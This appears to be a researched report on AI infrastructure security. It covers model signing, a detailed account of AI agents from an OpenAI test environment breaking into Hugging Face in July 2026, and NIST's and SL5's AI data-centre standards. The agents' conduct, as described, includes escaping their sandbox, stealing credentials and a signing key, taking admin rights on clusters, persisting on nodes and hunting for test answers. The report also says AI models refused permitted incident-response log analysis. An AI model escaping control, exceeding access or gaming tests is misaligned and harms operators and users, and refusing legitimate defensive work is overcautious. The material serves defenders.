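A digital signature lets a user check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, an open standard, takes a fingerprint of each file in a model's folder and signs the fingerprints as a set. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue this way, but that checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. Red Hat ships a tool that can check the signature automatically on Kubernetes before the model starts.

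Signing helps only with the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs the weights but not the templates and settings that accompany them. Signing and checking the whole bundle prevents this attack, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do this. Users also often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. This changes the file, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this gap.

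Signatures protect against impostors and tampering after release, but not against an attacker who controls the publisher's systems. LiteLLM admits that in the October attack its own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a user who checked the signature would have found it valid.

### Loading a model in isolation

The strongest protection against a malicious pickle file is not to load one. A team can require safetensors for every model it downloads, but it has to make sure its software doesn't load a pickle copy from the same repository. Safetensors also doesn't protect against code in other files that come with the model, or against weights trained to give harmful answers.

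If a model exists only as a pickle file, the team can load it once on a temporary machine with no credentials and no network connection, save the weights as safetensors, and then delete the machine. Malicious code might still run, but it would find nothing to steal and couldn't send data out. A virtual machine is safer for this than a container. The conversion works for ordinary weights but not for models that need custom Python objects, which are often the same models that the weights-only mode rejects.

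Isolation is less reliable for detecting malicious files. Pradhan and colleagues also tested attacks that stay inactive when they detect a virtual machine, and only one of ten scanners flagged the hardest version. A pickle file that behaves normally in an isolated test may therefore still be unsafe to load on a machine that holds real credentials.

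## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents left a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish their models and datasets. They got in through a program that opens strangers' dataset files and that ran where real credentials were accessible. Over a weekend they gained administrator rights on some of Hugging Face's internal Kubernetes clusters. After the break-in they rarely needed to exploit another software flaw, because the credentials they found were valid and several gave far more rights than their purpose required.

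Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gives a much fuller account and corrects some of the early details.

### Why Hugging Face opens strangers' files

Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face. The dataset-processing service converts the upload to a common format so that visitors can browse and search it on the website without downloading it. Because datasets come in many formats and their parts may be in several places, the uploader can include a configuration that describes where the data is and how to load it. A worker, a program running in a Kubernetes pod, follows that configuration.

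Hugging Face can't refuse strangers' files, because handling them is its whole purpose. Willison (2026) quotes the commentator Martin Alderson, who says the service has "more interfaces than I can count which run untrusted models and code". ZenML's *LLMOps database* describes the conflict between flexible loading and security as endemic to platforms that host users' machine-learning content.

This was riskier because tricking a worker would put an attacker inside the production environment. According to ZenML, the workers ran in production pods with access to secrets, internal networks and cloud credentials.

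### Reading the worker's secrets, then running code

The agents first tried to make a worker fetch credentials from a web address inside Amazon's cloud. Elastic, a security software company, reports that this failed because the loader accepted remote addresses only if they were on an approved list. But this restriction didn't apply to files on the worker itself.

The agents got around the list with HDF5, a format for scientific data. An HDF5 file can refer to another file for some of its contents. The agents supplied a dataset that pointed to local files in the worker's pod, and the worker read those files and returned their contents as if they were part of the dataset. This gave the agents the worker's source code and its environment variables, which included secrets and tokens. Anzenna, a security company, lists a fixed database password among the secrets.

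The second flaw let the agents run Python code of their choice. The loader used Jinja2, a Python tool that fills in templates (text with placeholders for values). A placeholder can also contain an expression, which Jinja2 evaluates. The loader evaluated templates from the dataset's configuration, so the agents could write one that ran their code. As with pickle files, something meant to describe data could also carry instructions. The stolen source code presumably made this flaw easier to find.

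Hugging Face's first disclosure described both flaws as ways to run code. *Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026) relied on that description to argue that anyone who processes outside data needs the same controls used on machines that automatically build and test code. The advice is sound, but the description was later corrected, and blocking unexpected programs on the worker wouldn't have stopped the HDF5 leak because the worker was only reading files. The leak would have done much less harm if the worker had held no secrets.

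### From one worker to whole clusters

The machines in a Kubernetes cluster are called nodes. Each node uses its own identity to make requests to the cluster's central API server, and programs in pods usually have identities called service accounts. The agents moved through the clusters by using each identity to get a more powerful one.

A virtual machine on Amazon's cloud can get temporary credentials from a local metadata service to prove which machine it is. Hugging Face's pods could also reach this service. From inside the worker's pod, the agents obtained the node's credentials and logged in to the API server as the node. Such theft is hard to detect. Microsoft notes that AI containers have legitimate reasons to call the equivalent service on its own cloud, so the records show only a routine request.

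Kubernetes lets a node request tokens for the service accounts of the pods it runs. Posing as the node, the agents obtained tokens, valid for 24 hours, for the drivers that connect pods to storage. The drivers' accounts had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, at 19:53 UTC on Saturday 11 July the agents created a privileged pod with access to the node's whole file system and became root on the node. The result was the same as a container escape, but Kubernetes had carried out a permitted request. The agents spread to eleven nodes using pods that kept restarting, so deleting the pods would not have been enough to remove the agents.

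Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in objects called Secrets, and the agents found 136 keys in a single production Secret. Encryption on disk didn't protect these keys. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), it protects against someone who steals the disk, but the API server decrypts a Secret for anyone with permission to read it.

One of the keys could add machines to Hugging Face's private network, which runs on software from the company Tailscale. At 21:23 the agents used it to connect a node they controlled. Tailscale says they enrolled 181 nodes this way, while noze says they reached 181 enrolled devices, so it isn't clear how many machines the agents added themselves. Tailscale found no flaw in its product but wrote that it should have been able to prevent the misuse.

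The same Secret held the credential for an internal service connector that several clusters shared. A setup error had put the connector's account in system:masters, a Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. At 22:43, less than three hours after creating the privileged pod, the agents used this credential to become administrators of two clusters within one second.

Hugging Face's services recognised each other partly by signed identity tokens, and the agents also stole the private key used to sign them. This let them issue their own tokens. trackr.live considers this the most worrying theft, because a stolen token soon expires but a stolen signing key works until every service stops trusting it. The issuer also has no record of tokens that somebody else made. A service can still reject a correctly signed token on other grounds, but the targeted services accepted the forged ones.

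The agents also obtained a token with permission to change code in a few of Hugging Face's private GitHub repositories. They opened a pull request (a proposed code change) to probe the system that builds and tests the company's software. A policy restricting what that system could run blocked malicious changes to its build scripts, and none of the agents' proposed changes reached a released product.

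### The scale of the attack

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, counts 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The company recovered most of this history from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, so the total covers only the actions it could reconstruct.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July, by which time they had taken 4,914 of the recovered actions. Hugging Face later clarified that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside its systems. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total.

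Most of the agents' actions failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) also reports, citing Adrien Carreira, one of the timeline's authors, that the agents marked every destructive command they sent to the cloud provider as a dry run, which simulates the command without carrying it out. Hugging Face was therefore lucky partly because the agents were cautious. An intruder who wanted to delete data or demand a ransom might have done far more damage with the same access rights.

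### What the agents accessed

The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face found that they had accessed customer content in only five datasets, which held solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of AI models' hacking ability. They also read an internal database of search records from the dataset service. They didn't change it, and network records rule out bulk copying.

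Dubach warns that the figure of five is easy to misread, because it counts customer datasets and doesn't measure how far the agents got into the company's own systems. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, another early account, reposts an article from The Register and says the agents accessed only three partial datasets. Hugging Face's own figure is better because it comes from the company's detailed reconstruction.

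Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small web applications that users host on the platform. Its published container images and software packages matched their expected fingerprints. This was probably the most important finding for people who download models. noze notes that the finding comes from Hugging Face's own report and that no independent forensic team had confirmed it. Hugging Face did bring in outside forensic specialists, and it advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

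### An alert that didn't wake anyone

Hugging Face's security system detected the intrusion. It uses a language model to sort security signals and look for connections between them, and the company credited this process with uncovering the attack. According to the later timeline, the system connected some of the signals but didn't raise the alert's priority or call the staff on duty. The agents remained inside until the security team cut their network access on Monday 13 July.

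Rob Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, says the agents' early probes were each too weak to prompt an investigation. But by Saturday evening the agents were creating privileged pods and reading production keys, which should have been enough to call somebody in. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

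The token requests, for example, are difficult to monitor because nodes constantly renew tokens for their pods, so an alert on every request would be useless. trackr.live suggests looking for a node that requests a token for a service account that no pod on that node uses. This requires an up-to-date list of which pods are on which nodes, and such lists can stop updating without anyone noticing.

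Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to help analyse the logs, but they refused much of the work because it involved real attack code. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, because the rest were in encoded messages. If the team had not decoded those messages, it might have missed credentials that it needed to replace.

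### Rebuilding about a third of the infrastructure

Hugging Face fixed both flaws in the loader, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It tightened the rules on which pods its clusters accept and blocked all pods from reaching the metadata service.

Hugging Face also rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images. Lee and Red Sky Alliance both report this figure, which comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote. The post-mortem draws on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's response team, according to a Cloud Security Alliance press release (2026).

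The agents had scattered code from their cybersecurity test across the company's systems, and much of it looked like rootkits. When the team couldn't tell whether they had found a real rootkit or test code, they rebuilt the machine. This was sensible, because mistaking one real rootkit for test code could have let an intruder back in. The rebuilds therefore don't mean that the agents took over a third of the company's machines.

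Replacing the signing key was also complicated, because services that check tokens often keep a copy of the matching public key, sometimes for hours. Until a service refreshes its copy, it may still accept an unexpired token signed with the stolen key. trackr.live therefore advises organisations to record how long each of their services keeps its copy, which few have done.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

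### Ordinary cloud mistakes

Most of the weaknesses could have existed at any company that uses Kubernetes. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's view that the weaknesses were familiar and a capable human could have exploited them.

| Weakness | Remedy | What the remedy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pods could reach the metadata service | Block access from pods | Some system components need the service, and pods on the host's own network may still reach it |
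| Storage drivers could create pods anywhere | Narrower permissions, and a rule against privileged pods | A stolen node identity can still request other accounts' tokens |
| Clusters shared a connector with unrestricted rights | A separate, limited credential for each cluster | Administrators have more credentials to manage |
| The signing key was in a Kubernetes Secret | A key service that signs tokens without releasing the key | An intruder can still request signatures unless something checks each request |
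| The network key was long-lived and reusable | Short-lived credentials | They take work to set up, so many organisations put it off |

A newer version of Kubernetes would probably not have prevented the token theft. Since version 1.33, Kubernetes has by default limited the services for which a node can request tokens. But nearly every pod has a token for the API server, so, according to trackr.live, the agents' requests would very likely still have succeeded.

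The agents' speed made these mistakes more damaging by reducing the time available to respond, but it didn't cause them. trackr.live argues that a person with the connector's credential would have had the same administrator rights "by lunch". The agents' persistence also mattered, because they could try thousands of routes that led nowhere.

### What was specific to an AI platform

The way in was much more typical of an AI platform. An ordinary company can refuse files from strangers or accept only a few simple formats, but a dataset platform has to read files in complicated formats and follow instructions from the people who upload them. Hugging Face was also a target because it stored test material that AI developers share there. Anyone can publish on the platform, so the agents could use public datasets to store their own files and pass messages.

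Security experts disagree about how much ordinary defences can do against such agents. Gadi Evron, who co-edited the post-mortem, argues that "agents find a way" and that companies need controls within the agents themselves. This advice is useful to companies that run agents, but Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's. Hugging Face's list of priorities is more conventional: strict isolation for tests, narrow trust between systems, short-lived credentials, no access to the metadata service, and faster detection. Evidence from the attack mostly supports that list. The approved list of addresses stopped the agents' first attempts to get credentials, and the policy on build scripts remained effective even after they gained write access to code.

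The post-mortem also recommends planting fake credentials, since agents have trouble telling them from real ones. A few fakes among the 136 keys might have given Hugging Face a clear warning on Saturday evening, if the alert had reached someone.

Isolating the workers is probably the most valuable change for a service that reads strangers' data. Each worker could run in its own virtual machine, with no route to the internal network or the metadata service, and a credential that only lets it save the result of its current job. An attacker who found another flaw in the loader could then corrupt the preview of their own dataset, but would need a further flaw to reach anything else.

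## NIST's draft analysis of AI data centre security

Hugging Face learned which defences it lacked only after the agents had broken in. Operators normally look for such gaps in advance by comparing their systems with a security standard, but no established standard covers AI data centres. On 27 July 2026, NIST published a draft, Special Publication (SP) 800-239, intended to lay the groundwork for one. The draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and describes the threats and some possible solutions. Its list of threats is useful, but most of its solutions are general advice, and it has no requirements that an operator could check a system against.

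### Starting from supercomputers

The US government's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. AI clusters have inherited much of their design from supercomputers, so Guo and Tomlinson began with NIST's existing security guidance for supercomputers and looked for what it did not cover.

NIST had produced the supercomputer guidance in two stages. SP 800-223 (NIST, 2024) set out a reference architecture (a standard description of a system's main parts) and analysed the threats. SP 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) turned this work into a control overlay, which adapts a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to one kind of system. The catalogue's controls range from passwords to door locks. NIST also groups them into baselines for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. The supercomputer overlay starts from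 the moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls, taking into account how much they slow the machines down.

SP 800-239 is the analysis stage, so AI data centres don't have their own overlay yet. Comparing them with supercomputers saves a lot of work, but the match is imperfect because supercomputer users are mostly researchers with named accounts, whereas an AI service may answer requests from anybody.

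### How a request passes through the four zones

The draft divides an AI data centre into four zones. A user's question arrives in the access zone, where an AI gateway can filter out sensitive information, limit how many requests a user makes and choose a server to process the question. The server is in the computing zone, which contains the accelerators and the fast networks between them. Before answering, the server may look up documents in the data storage zone. The management zone contains the job schedulers and the tools that administrators use to configure and monitor everything else.

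The access zone differs most from its supercomputing equivalent. On a supercomputer, it mainly lets researchers log in and move their data. In an AI data centre, it also handles requests from outside applications and exchanges datasets with other organisations, so Guo and Tomlinson consider it more exposed.

NIST's draft analysis notes that some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves, which gives the operator more time to notice a theft. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy out a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, but at 100 megabits per second it would take about 22 hours.

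### Differences and the threats they create

Guo and Tomlinson list the differences in one chapter and the threats in another, and rarely connect the two. The table pairs differences with threats where the connection is reasonably clear.

| Difference from a supercomputer | Related threat |
|---|---|
| More accelerators in each server and rack | Frequent hardware failures, which can halt training and make monitoring harder |
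| Many kinds of accelerator, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium | More firmware and drivers to attack, often with too little monitoring |
| Heavy use of high-bandwidth memory | Data left behind for the next tenant |
| Calculations that use fewer bits per number | None given |
| Constant bursts of traffic among tens of thousands of accelerators | Attacks that are hard to detect in real time |
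| A large, fast-changing collection of AI libraries | Malicious packages and models |
| Growing use of Kubernetes and virtual machines | Container escapes, hypervisor flaws and attacks on the orchestrator's interfaces |
| Vast stores of raw data, much of it from outside | Theft and poisoning of training data |
| A gateway that accepts outside requests | Model copying, malicious prompts and overload |

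Supercomputers rely on fast file systems, while AI data centres keep most of their raw data in object storage. An object is a piece of data stored with a unique ID and a description, and programs can only store or retrieve it whole. This simplicity lets object storage grow very large at low cost. AI systems also copy data into other forms, such as databases that find documents by meaning, so the operator has to protect several versions of the same information.

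The draft has little detail on orchestration. Its section on the subject names only Slurm and Kubernetes and doesn't address the basic question of who may submit a job, which was the problem in the attacks on Ray.

Some companies now train one model across several data centres, because a single site may not have enough power or space. Guo and Tomlinson warn that this exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers could intercept or alter the traffic. Their example is Microsoft, which connects its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables. These are safer than the public internet, but they still run long distances outside guarded buildings.

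### Which of the threats are specific to AI

The draft groups its threats and challenges under 14 headings. Some apply to almost any large organisation, such as employees abusing their access, suppliers delivering tampered equipment, and privacy laws requiring careful records. The sections on more specific threats are more useful to an AI operator.

Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty chip gets a calculation wrong without reporting an error. Many defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests. The errors can cause a badly trained model or a wrong answer without any attacker being involved, and an operator who sees strange results may have trouble telling a faulty chip from tampering. Google's defence combines software checks, hardware screening and redundant equipment.

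Attackers can also overload an AI service with inputs designed to require a lot of computation. Some models, such as those that detect financial fraud, learn continuously from new data, and an attacker can harm them by delaying that data. In a distillation attack, an attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to train a cheaper copy. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, so protecting the weight files doesn't prevent the theft.

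The draft covers accelerators only briefly, with a few sentences on data left in GPU memory and on bit flips, which it presents only as a way to make models less accurate. It cites GPUHammer but none of the later attacks that gave attackers control of the host. Guo and Tomlinson also mention "malicious power/thermal attacks" by tenants without explaining how these would work.

In the draft, Guo and Tomlinson write that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first confirmed attack has fallen "by more than 1,000" since 2018, but they don't give a unit, so the statistic is unusable as it stands.

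### What the draft recommends

Guo and Tomlinson offer six groups of solutions, which they describe as a foundation rather than a complete list. Three of the groups include advice specific to AI.

To detect distillation, the draft recommends logging users' queries together with the model's answers. Each query in such an attack can look legitimate, so the attack is visible only in the pattern across queries. The logs would contain every user's prompts and would be worth stealing, a drawback the draft doesn't discuss.

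NIST's draft analysis also recommends that a person check a new model's version and permissions and give final approval before it goes into use. This should catch mistakes and some tampering, though the reviewer can't see a hidden change in billions of weights.

For long training runs, the draft describes a technique called dynamic replay. Each training step processes many small batches of examples. If a machine fails partway through a step, the surviving machines recompute only the lost batches, so the job doesn't have to go back to its last checkpoint. This mainly improves reliability, but it would also reduce the damage from an attack that crashes machines.

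The rest of the draft's advice is mostly good general practice. It recommends that operators monitor their systems, build in security from the start and adopt zero trust, which means checking every request even when it comes from inside the network. Guo and Tomlinson overstate the benefit of zero trust when they write that it prevents an attacker from stealing a model even after one component is compromised, because that depends on how much access the component has. At Hugging Face, one stolen credential was enough to take over two clusters.

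In the section on confidential computing, Guo and Tomlinson write that the technology keeps data isolated even from the data centre's operator. But the draft doesn't mention TEE.fail, which had become public nine months earlier, or the chipmakers' position that physical attacks are out of scope.

The draft's solutions also don't address several of the threats it identifies, so it works better as a checklist of threats than as a guide to defences. Guo and Tomlinson warn about data left in GPU memory but don't tell operators to clear it between tenants. They give no advice on error-correcting memory, hardware partitions within a GPU or securing the computers that administer servers.

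### Baseboard management controllers

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer that works independently of a server's operating system. Administrators can use it to restart the server remotely, update its firmware and change how it starts up. It also reports temperature, power use and fan speed. In an AI data centre, the BMCs connect to the management zone through a separate network.

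Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most serious threats to AI data centres. For BMCs, they list leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that give full remote access, memory errors, and ways to get from the BMC into the server.

An attacker who controls a BMC may also be able to tamper with UEFI, the firmware that starts the operating system. Malicious code there can remain even after the disk is replaced. Guo and Tomlinson note that renting a whole server can give an attacker enough access to install such code. A provider of dedicated servers therefore has to check the firmware between customers as well as erase the disks.

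### A maximum-severity flaw in MegaRAC

CVE-2024-54085 is a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software that the company AMI makes and other companies build into their own hardware. MegaRAC accepts commands through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* describes how an attacker could bypass the login through Redfish, and classifies the method as spoofing, which generally means making a request appear to come from a trusted source.

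The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw had the maximum severity score of 10.0. Eclypsium, a firmware security company quoted in the article, said an attacker could control the server, install malware, alter its firmware or permanently disable parts of the motherboard.

The attack works over the management network or through the server's internal connection to the BMC. Putting BMCs on a separate network blocks the remote route for outsiders but leaves the internal one open. Someone who rents the whole server, or escapes from a container as root, could presumably use the internal connection. From the BMC, they might reach the management network and the BMCs of other servers.

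MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025) links to AMI's security advisory, so the maker doesn't dispute the flaw. The same record includes CISA's assessment of 24 June 2025, which found that attackers were already using the flaw, could automate the attack and could gain total control. CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities the next day, about three and a half months after its disclosure. Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the fix or stop using the product. CISA's listing confirms that attacks happened but doesn't show whether any hit an AI data centre.

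NIST lists MegaRAC versions 12 to 12.6 and 13 to 13.4 as affected, along with nine NetApp products. An operator may not know that a machine contains MegaRAC, and usually has to wait for the machine's manufacturer to adapt AMI's fix. Installing new firmware on thousands of servers can also interrupt training, so some operators will be tempted to delay it.

Tampering below the operating system may be hard to notice. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a joint demonstration with NVIDIA in which compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells products that look for such tampering, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but NVIDIA's participation makes the claim more credible.

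### Where general security standards fall short

In its gap analysis of February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation examined how well common general security standards suit data centres that train the most advanced AI models. These standards include SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) and SOC 2 (an audit that service providers use to reassure their customers). The foundation considers them effective for the systems they were designed for and still essential as a starting point, but it found that several of their assumptions fail in an AI training cluster.

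| Assumption | Why it fails in a training cluster |
|---|---|
| Defences belong mainly at the edge of the network | Most traffic stays inside the cluster |
| Security tools can inspect traffic on its way | Accelerator networks have no suitable points for this |
| A compromised management system affects a limited area | BMCs, orchestrators and firmware tools can spread an attack across the cluster |
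| Buyers can demand better security from suppliers | Few companies make the hardware, so buyers have little leverage |
| General rules for protecting data are enough | They don't identify weights and checkpoints as critical |
| Operators can isolate machines when they suspect an attack | Stopping a training run wastes very expensive computing time |
| Electronic emissions matter only at classified sites | State attackers may try to pick up signals that equipment gives off |

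These gaps affect audits as well as design. Under ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, an organisation has considerable freedom to choose its own controls and then shows that they work, so a company could presumably pass an audit with strong protection for customer records but weak protection for checkpoints. A certificate is therefore limited evidence that a training cluster is secure, unless the customer also asks what the audit covered.

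### Why monitoring at accelerator speed is hard

In an ordinary company, a security tool can copy network traffic and search it for signs of an attack. This is much harder in a training cluster because there is so much traffic. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection, would send 500 terabytes every second at full speed, and storing one minute of that traffic would take 30,000 terabytes.

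Inspecting the traffic before letting it through could also slow training. The accelerators repeatedly combine their results, and generally none can continue until all the results have arrived, so a delay on one connection can hold up thousands of machines. The traffic consists largely of numbers with no obvious meaning, so a tool that looks for known malicious patterns would find little to recognise.

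Monitoring is more practical on the systems that control the cluster and at the points where data enters or leaves it. Much less traffic passes through them, and anyone stealing a model has to move it out of the cluster. The draft also calls for careful logging on the machines that transfer data in and out. But monitoring the exits wouldn't detect an attacker who sabotages a model from inside the cluster, because sabotage doesn't require moving data out.

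Responding to an alert is also difficult. Shutting down part of a cluster may stop a run that has taken weeks, and the alert may turn out to have been caused by an ordinary hardware fault. The foundation recommends planning in advance for AI-specific incidents, such as stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints and sabotaged training, and allowing for long recovery times. It also notes that the field lacks a common vocabulary for these incidents, which makes it harder for companies to compare them.

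### Which baseline should an AI overlay use?

The foundation and NIST both prefer an overlay on existing controls to a new standard. The foundation proposes starting from the high baseline of SP 800-53 and recording where accelerator networks need different protection. It would also treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and management networks as "Tier-0", a term for the systems that control all the others. This means isolating those networks, restricting access to BMCs and vetting firmware suppliers.

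NIST's supercomputer overlay starts from the moderate baseline. Guo and Tomlinson intend to build on that overlay but don't specify a baseline for AI. The high baseline seems the better choice for companies that train the most advanced models, since governments may try to steal those models. It could be excessive for a university that fine-tunes public models. Even the high baseline may not be enough against state attackers, and the Security Level 5 standard proposes stricter controls to defend against them.

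NIST is also developing separate overlays for securing AI systems, but they won't replace one for data centres. Its January outline for predictive AI assumes in places that an organisation has already applied basic controls to its underlying IT system (NIST, 2026). If those controls don't suit AI hardware, the overlay for the AI system will rely on inadequate protection.

### Buildings, cooling and other omissions

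The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves out the site's perimeter, the building, the systems that manage power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff. Guo and Tomlinson discuss threats from suppliers and insiders, but leave full coverage of these areas to a related NIST initiative.

Recent events show why these areas matter. The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) reports that drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. In October, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until stores had to throw food away. Data centre cooling depends on similar control systems, and an attacker who stopped it could force thousands of accelerators to shut down without touching any software in the draft's four zones.

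NIST has begun work on the parts missing from its draft. Its programme for a workshop on 22 and 23 July lists sessions on buildings, power, staff and supply chains (NIST, 2026). Tomlinson also spoke there about a framework for AI data centre security standards, separately from Guo's talk on the draft. Tomlinson's employer, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has apparently changed its name since. In October, the US NSA (2026) called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Readers looking for later work may need to search under both names.

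### Voluntary for now

Companies don't have to follow the draft, but Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) argues that its recommendations could later become conditions of government contracts, citing SP 800-53 as a precedent. The law firm also notes that the draft describes security as a shared responsibility but puts more of the burden on data centre operators than on tenants or model owners. Wiley Rein has a commercial reason to stress the draft's importance because it helps companies respond to NIST consultations, but recommendations in SP 800-53 did become contract conditions.

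The draft's emphasis on operators makes sense for management controllers, drivers and tenant separation, which customers can't control. It helps less with malicious packages and model files, because customers choose much of the software they run.

The comment period closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a revision by early December. Its record for the work by Guo and Tomlinson lists only the July version. NIST's supercomputer overlay took a year to go from draft to final version, according to its *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* web page. At that pace, SP 800-239 would be final in mid-2027. The supercomputer overlay also came 27 months after the analysis it built on, so a matching overlay for AI might not arrive until autumn 2029 unless NIST works faster or develops it alongside the analysis.

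## The Security Level 5 standard

NIST may take until 2029 to turn its draft analysis into requirements for AI data centres, but the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first version of its own requirements in March 2026 and updated it in June. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out 43 controls for companies that build the most advanced models and expect a government to try to steal or sabotage those models. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND, a US research organisation, defined in 2024.

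### Five levels, each defined by an attacker

For its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for five groups of attackers. A security level is the protection a system needs to withstand one of these groups. For each level, RAND described a benchmark, a set of measures that would probably be enough to reach it.

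| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login and regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through a restricted interface, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four layers |
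| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

Levels 4 and 5 involve many of the same states but differ in how much effort those states make. Level 4 covers operations that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year, while level 5 covers the handful it cares about most. Thiergart and colleagues compare a level 5 operation to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, using knowledge years ahead of anything public. The attackers can also use infrastructure and access that their government has built up over decades, so each new operation costs less than it appears to from outside.

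The standard is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. A model that can do this research may be worth more to the company, and to a rival state, than anything the company sells.

### An overlay for work that can't wait

Like NIST's supercomputer guidance, the standard is a control overlay on SP 800-53. Many controls in that catalogue have blanks for each organisation to fill in. One, for example, requires a variety of technologies in whichever parts of a system the organisation chooses. For this control, the SL5 standard specifies the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and requires at least two from different suppliers on every connection.

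The 43 controls come from ten families in the catalogue, including access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. The first version covers only what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. A site that met all 43 controls would still not reach level 5, because the complete overlay will build on Impact Level 6, an existing US defence standard.

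The standard also covers more threats than RAND's levels, which address only the theft of weights. Thiergart and colleagues add sabotage, loss of service and the theft of research.

Under the standard, a company's most sensitive systems run on a network with no outside connections. This network contains Weight Enclaves, isolated areas for the systems that work directly with the protected weights. Only tested and signed code may run in these enclaves, and researchers can't use interactive coding tools such as notebooks there. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run elsewhere on the network.

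Racks in the enclaves need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. The shielding guards against eavesdroppers and against an advanced AI model that might deliberately vary the signals to send out data.

### Accelerators that don't trust the host

The accelerator controls assume that an attacker has taken over the host computer. They require the accelerator to protect itself in several ways:

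- **Identity.** Each chip has a key fixed during manufacture and stored where the host can't read it. Accelerators use such keys to verify each other and to sign attestation reports.
- **Memory.** The accelerator decides which parts of its memory the host may reach, and the host can't override it.
- **Connections.** Hardware encrypts everything that passes between accelerators.
- **Code.** The chip accepts only firmware signed by its maker, and checks a signature on every program before running it.
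- **Tampering.** Protection covers the processor cores and any memory that holds readable data, and may erase secrets if someone interferes with the chip.

Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips don't meet these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment in the host's processor, a dependence that TEE.fail exploited. Chipmakers also don't promise protection against the sophisticated physical attacks a state would use.

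Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs, so it meets part of the standard. The remaining features have to be in the chip's design before it goes to manufacture, so the standard tells companies to require them in purchase contracts while the maker is still designing the chip.

### Ascend-CC and the order of operations

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design by Dhar and colleagues, shows that an accelerator can protect data without trusting the host's processor at all. It takes its name from the AI chips of the Chinese company Huawei. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, which makes possible the sequence that the SL5 standard requires:

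1. Data arrives encrypted, and the host can't read it.
2. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory, then decrypts the data.
3. It does the calculation.
4. It encrypts the result, and only then lets the host reach that memory again.

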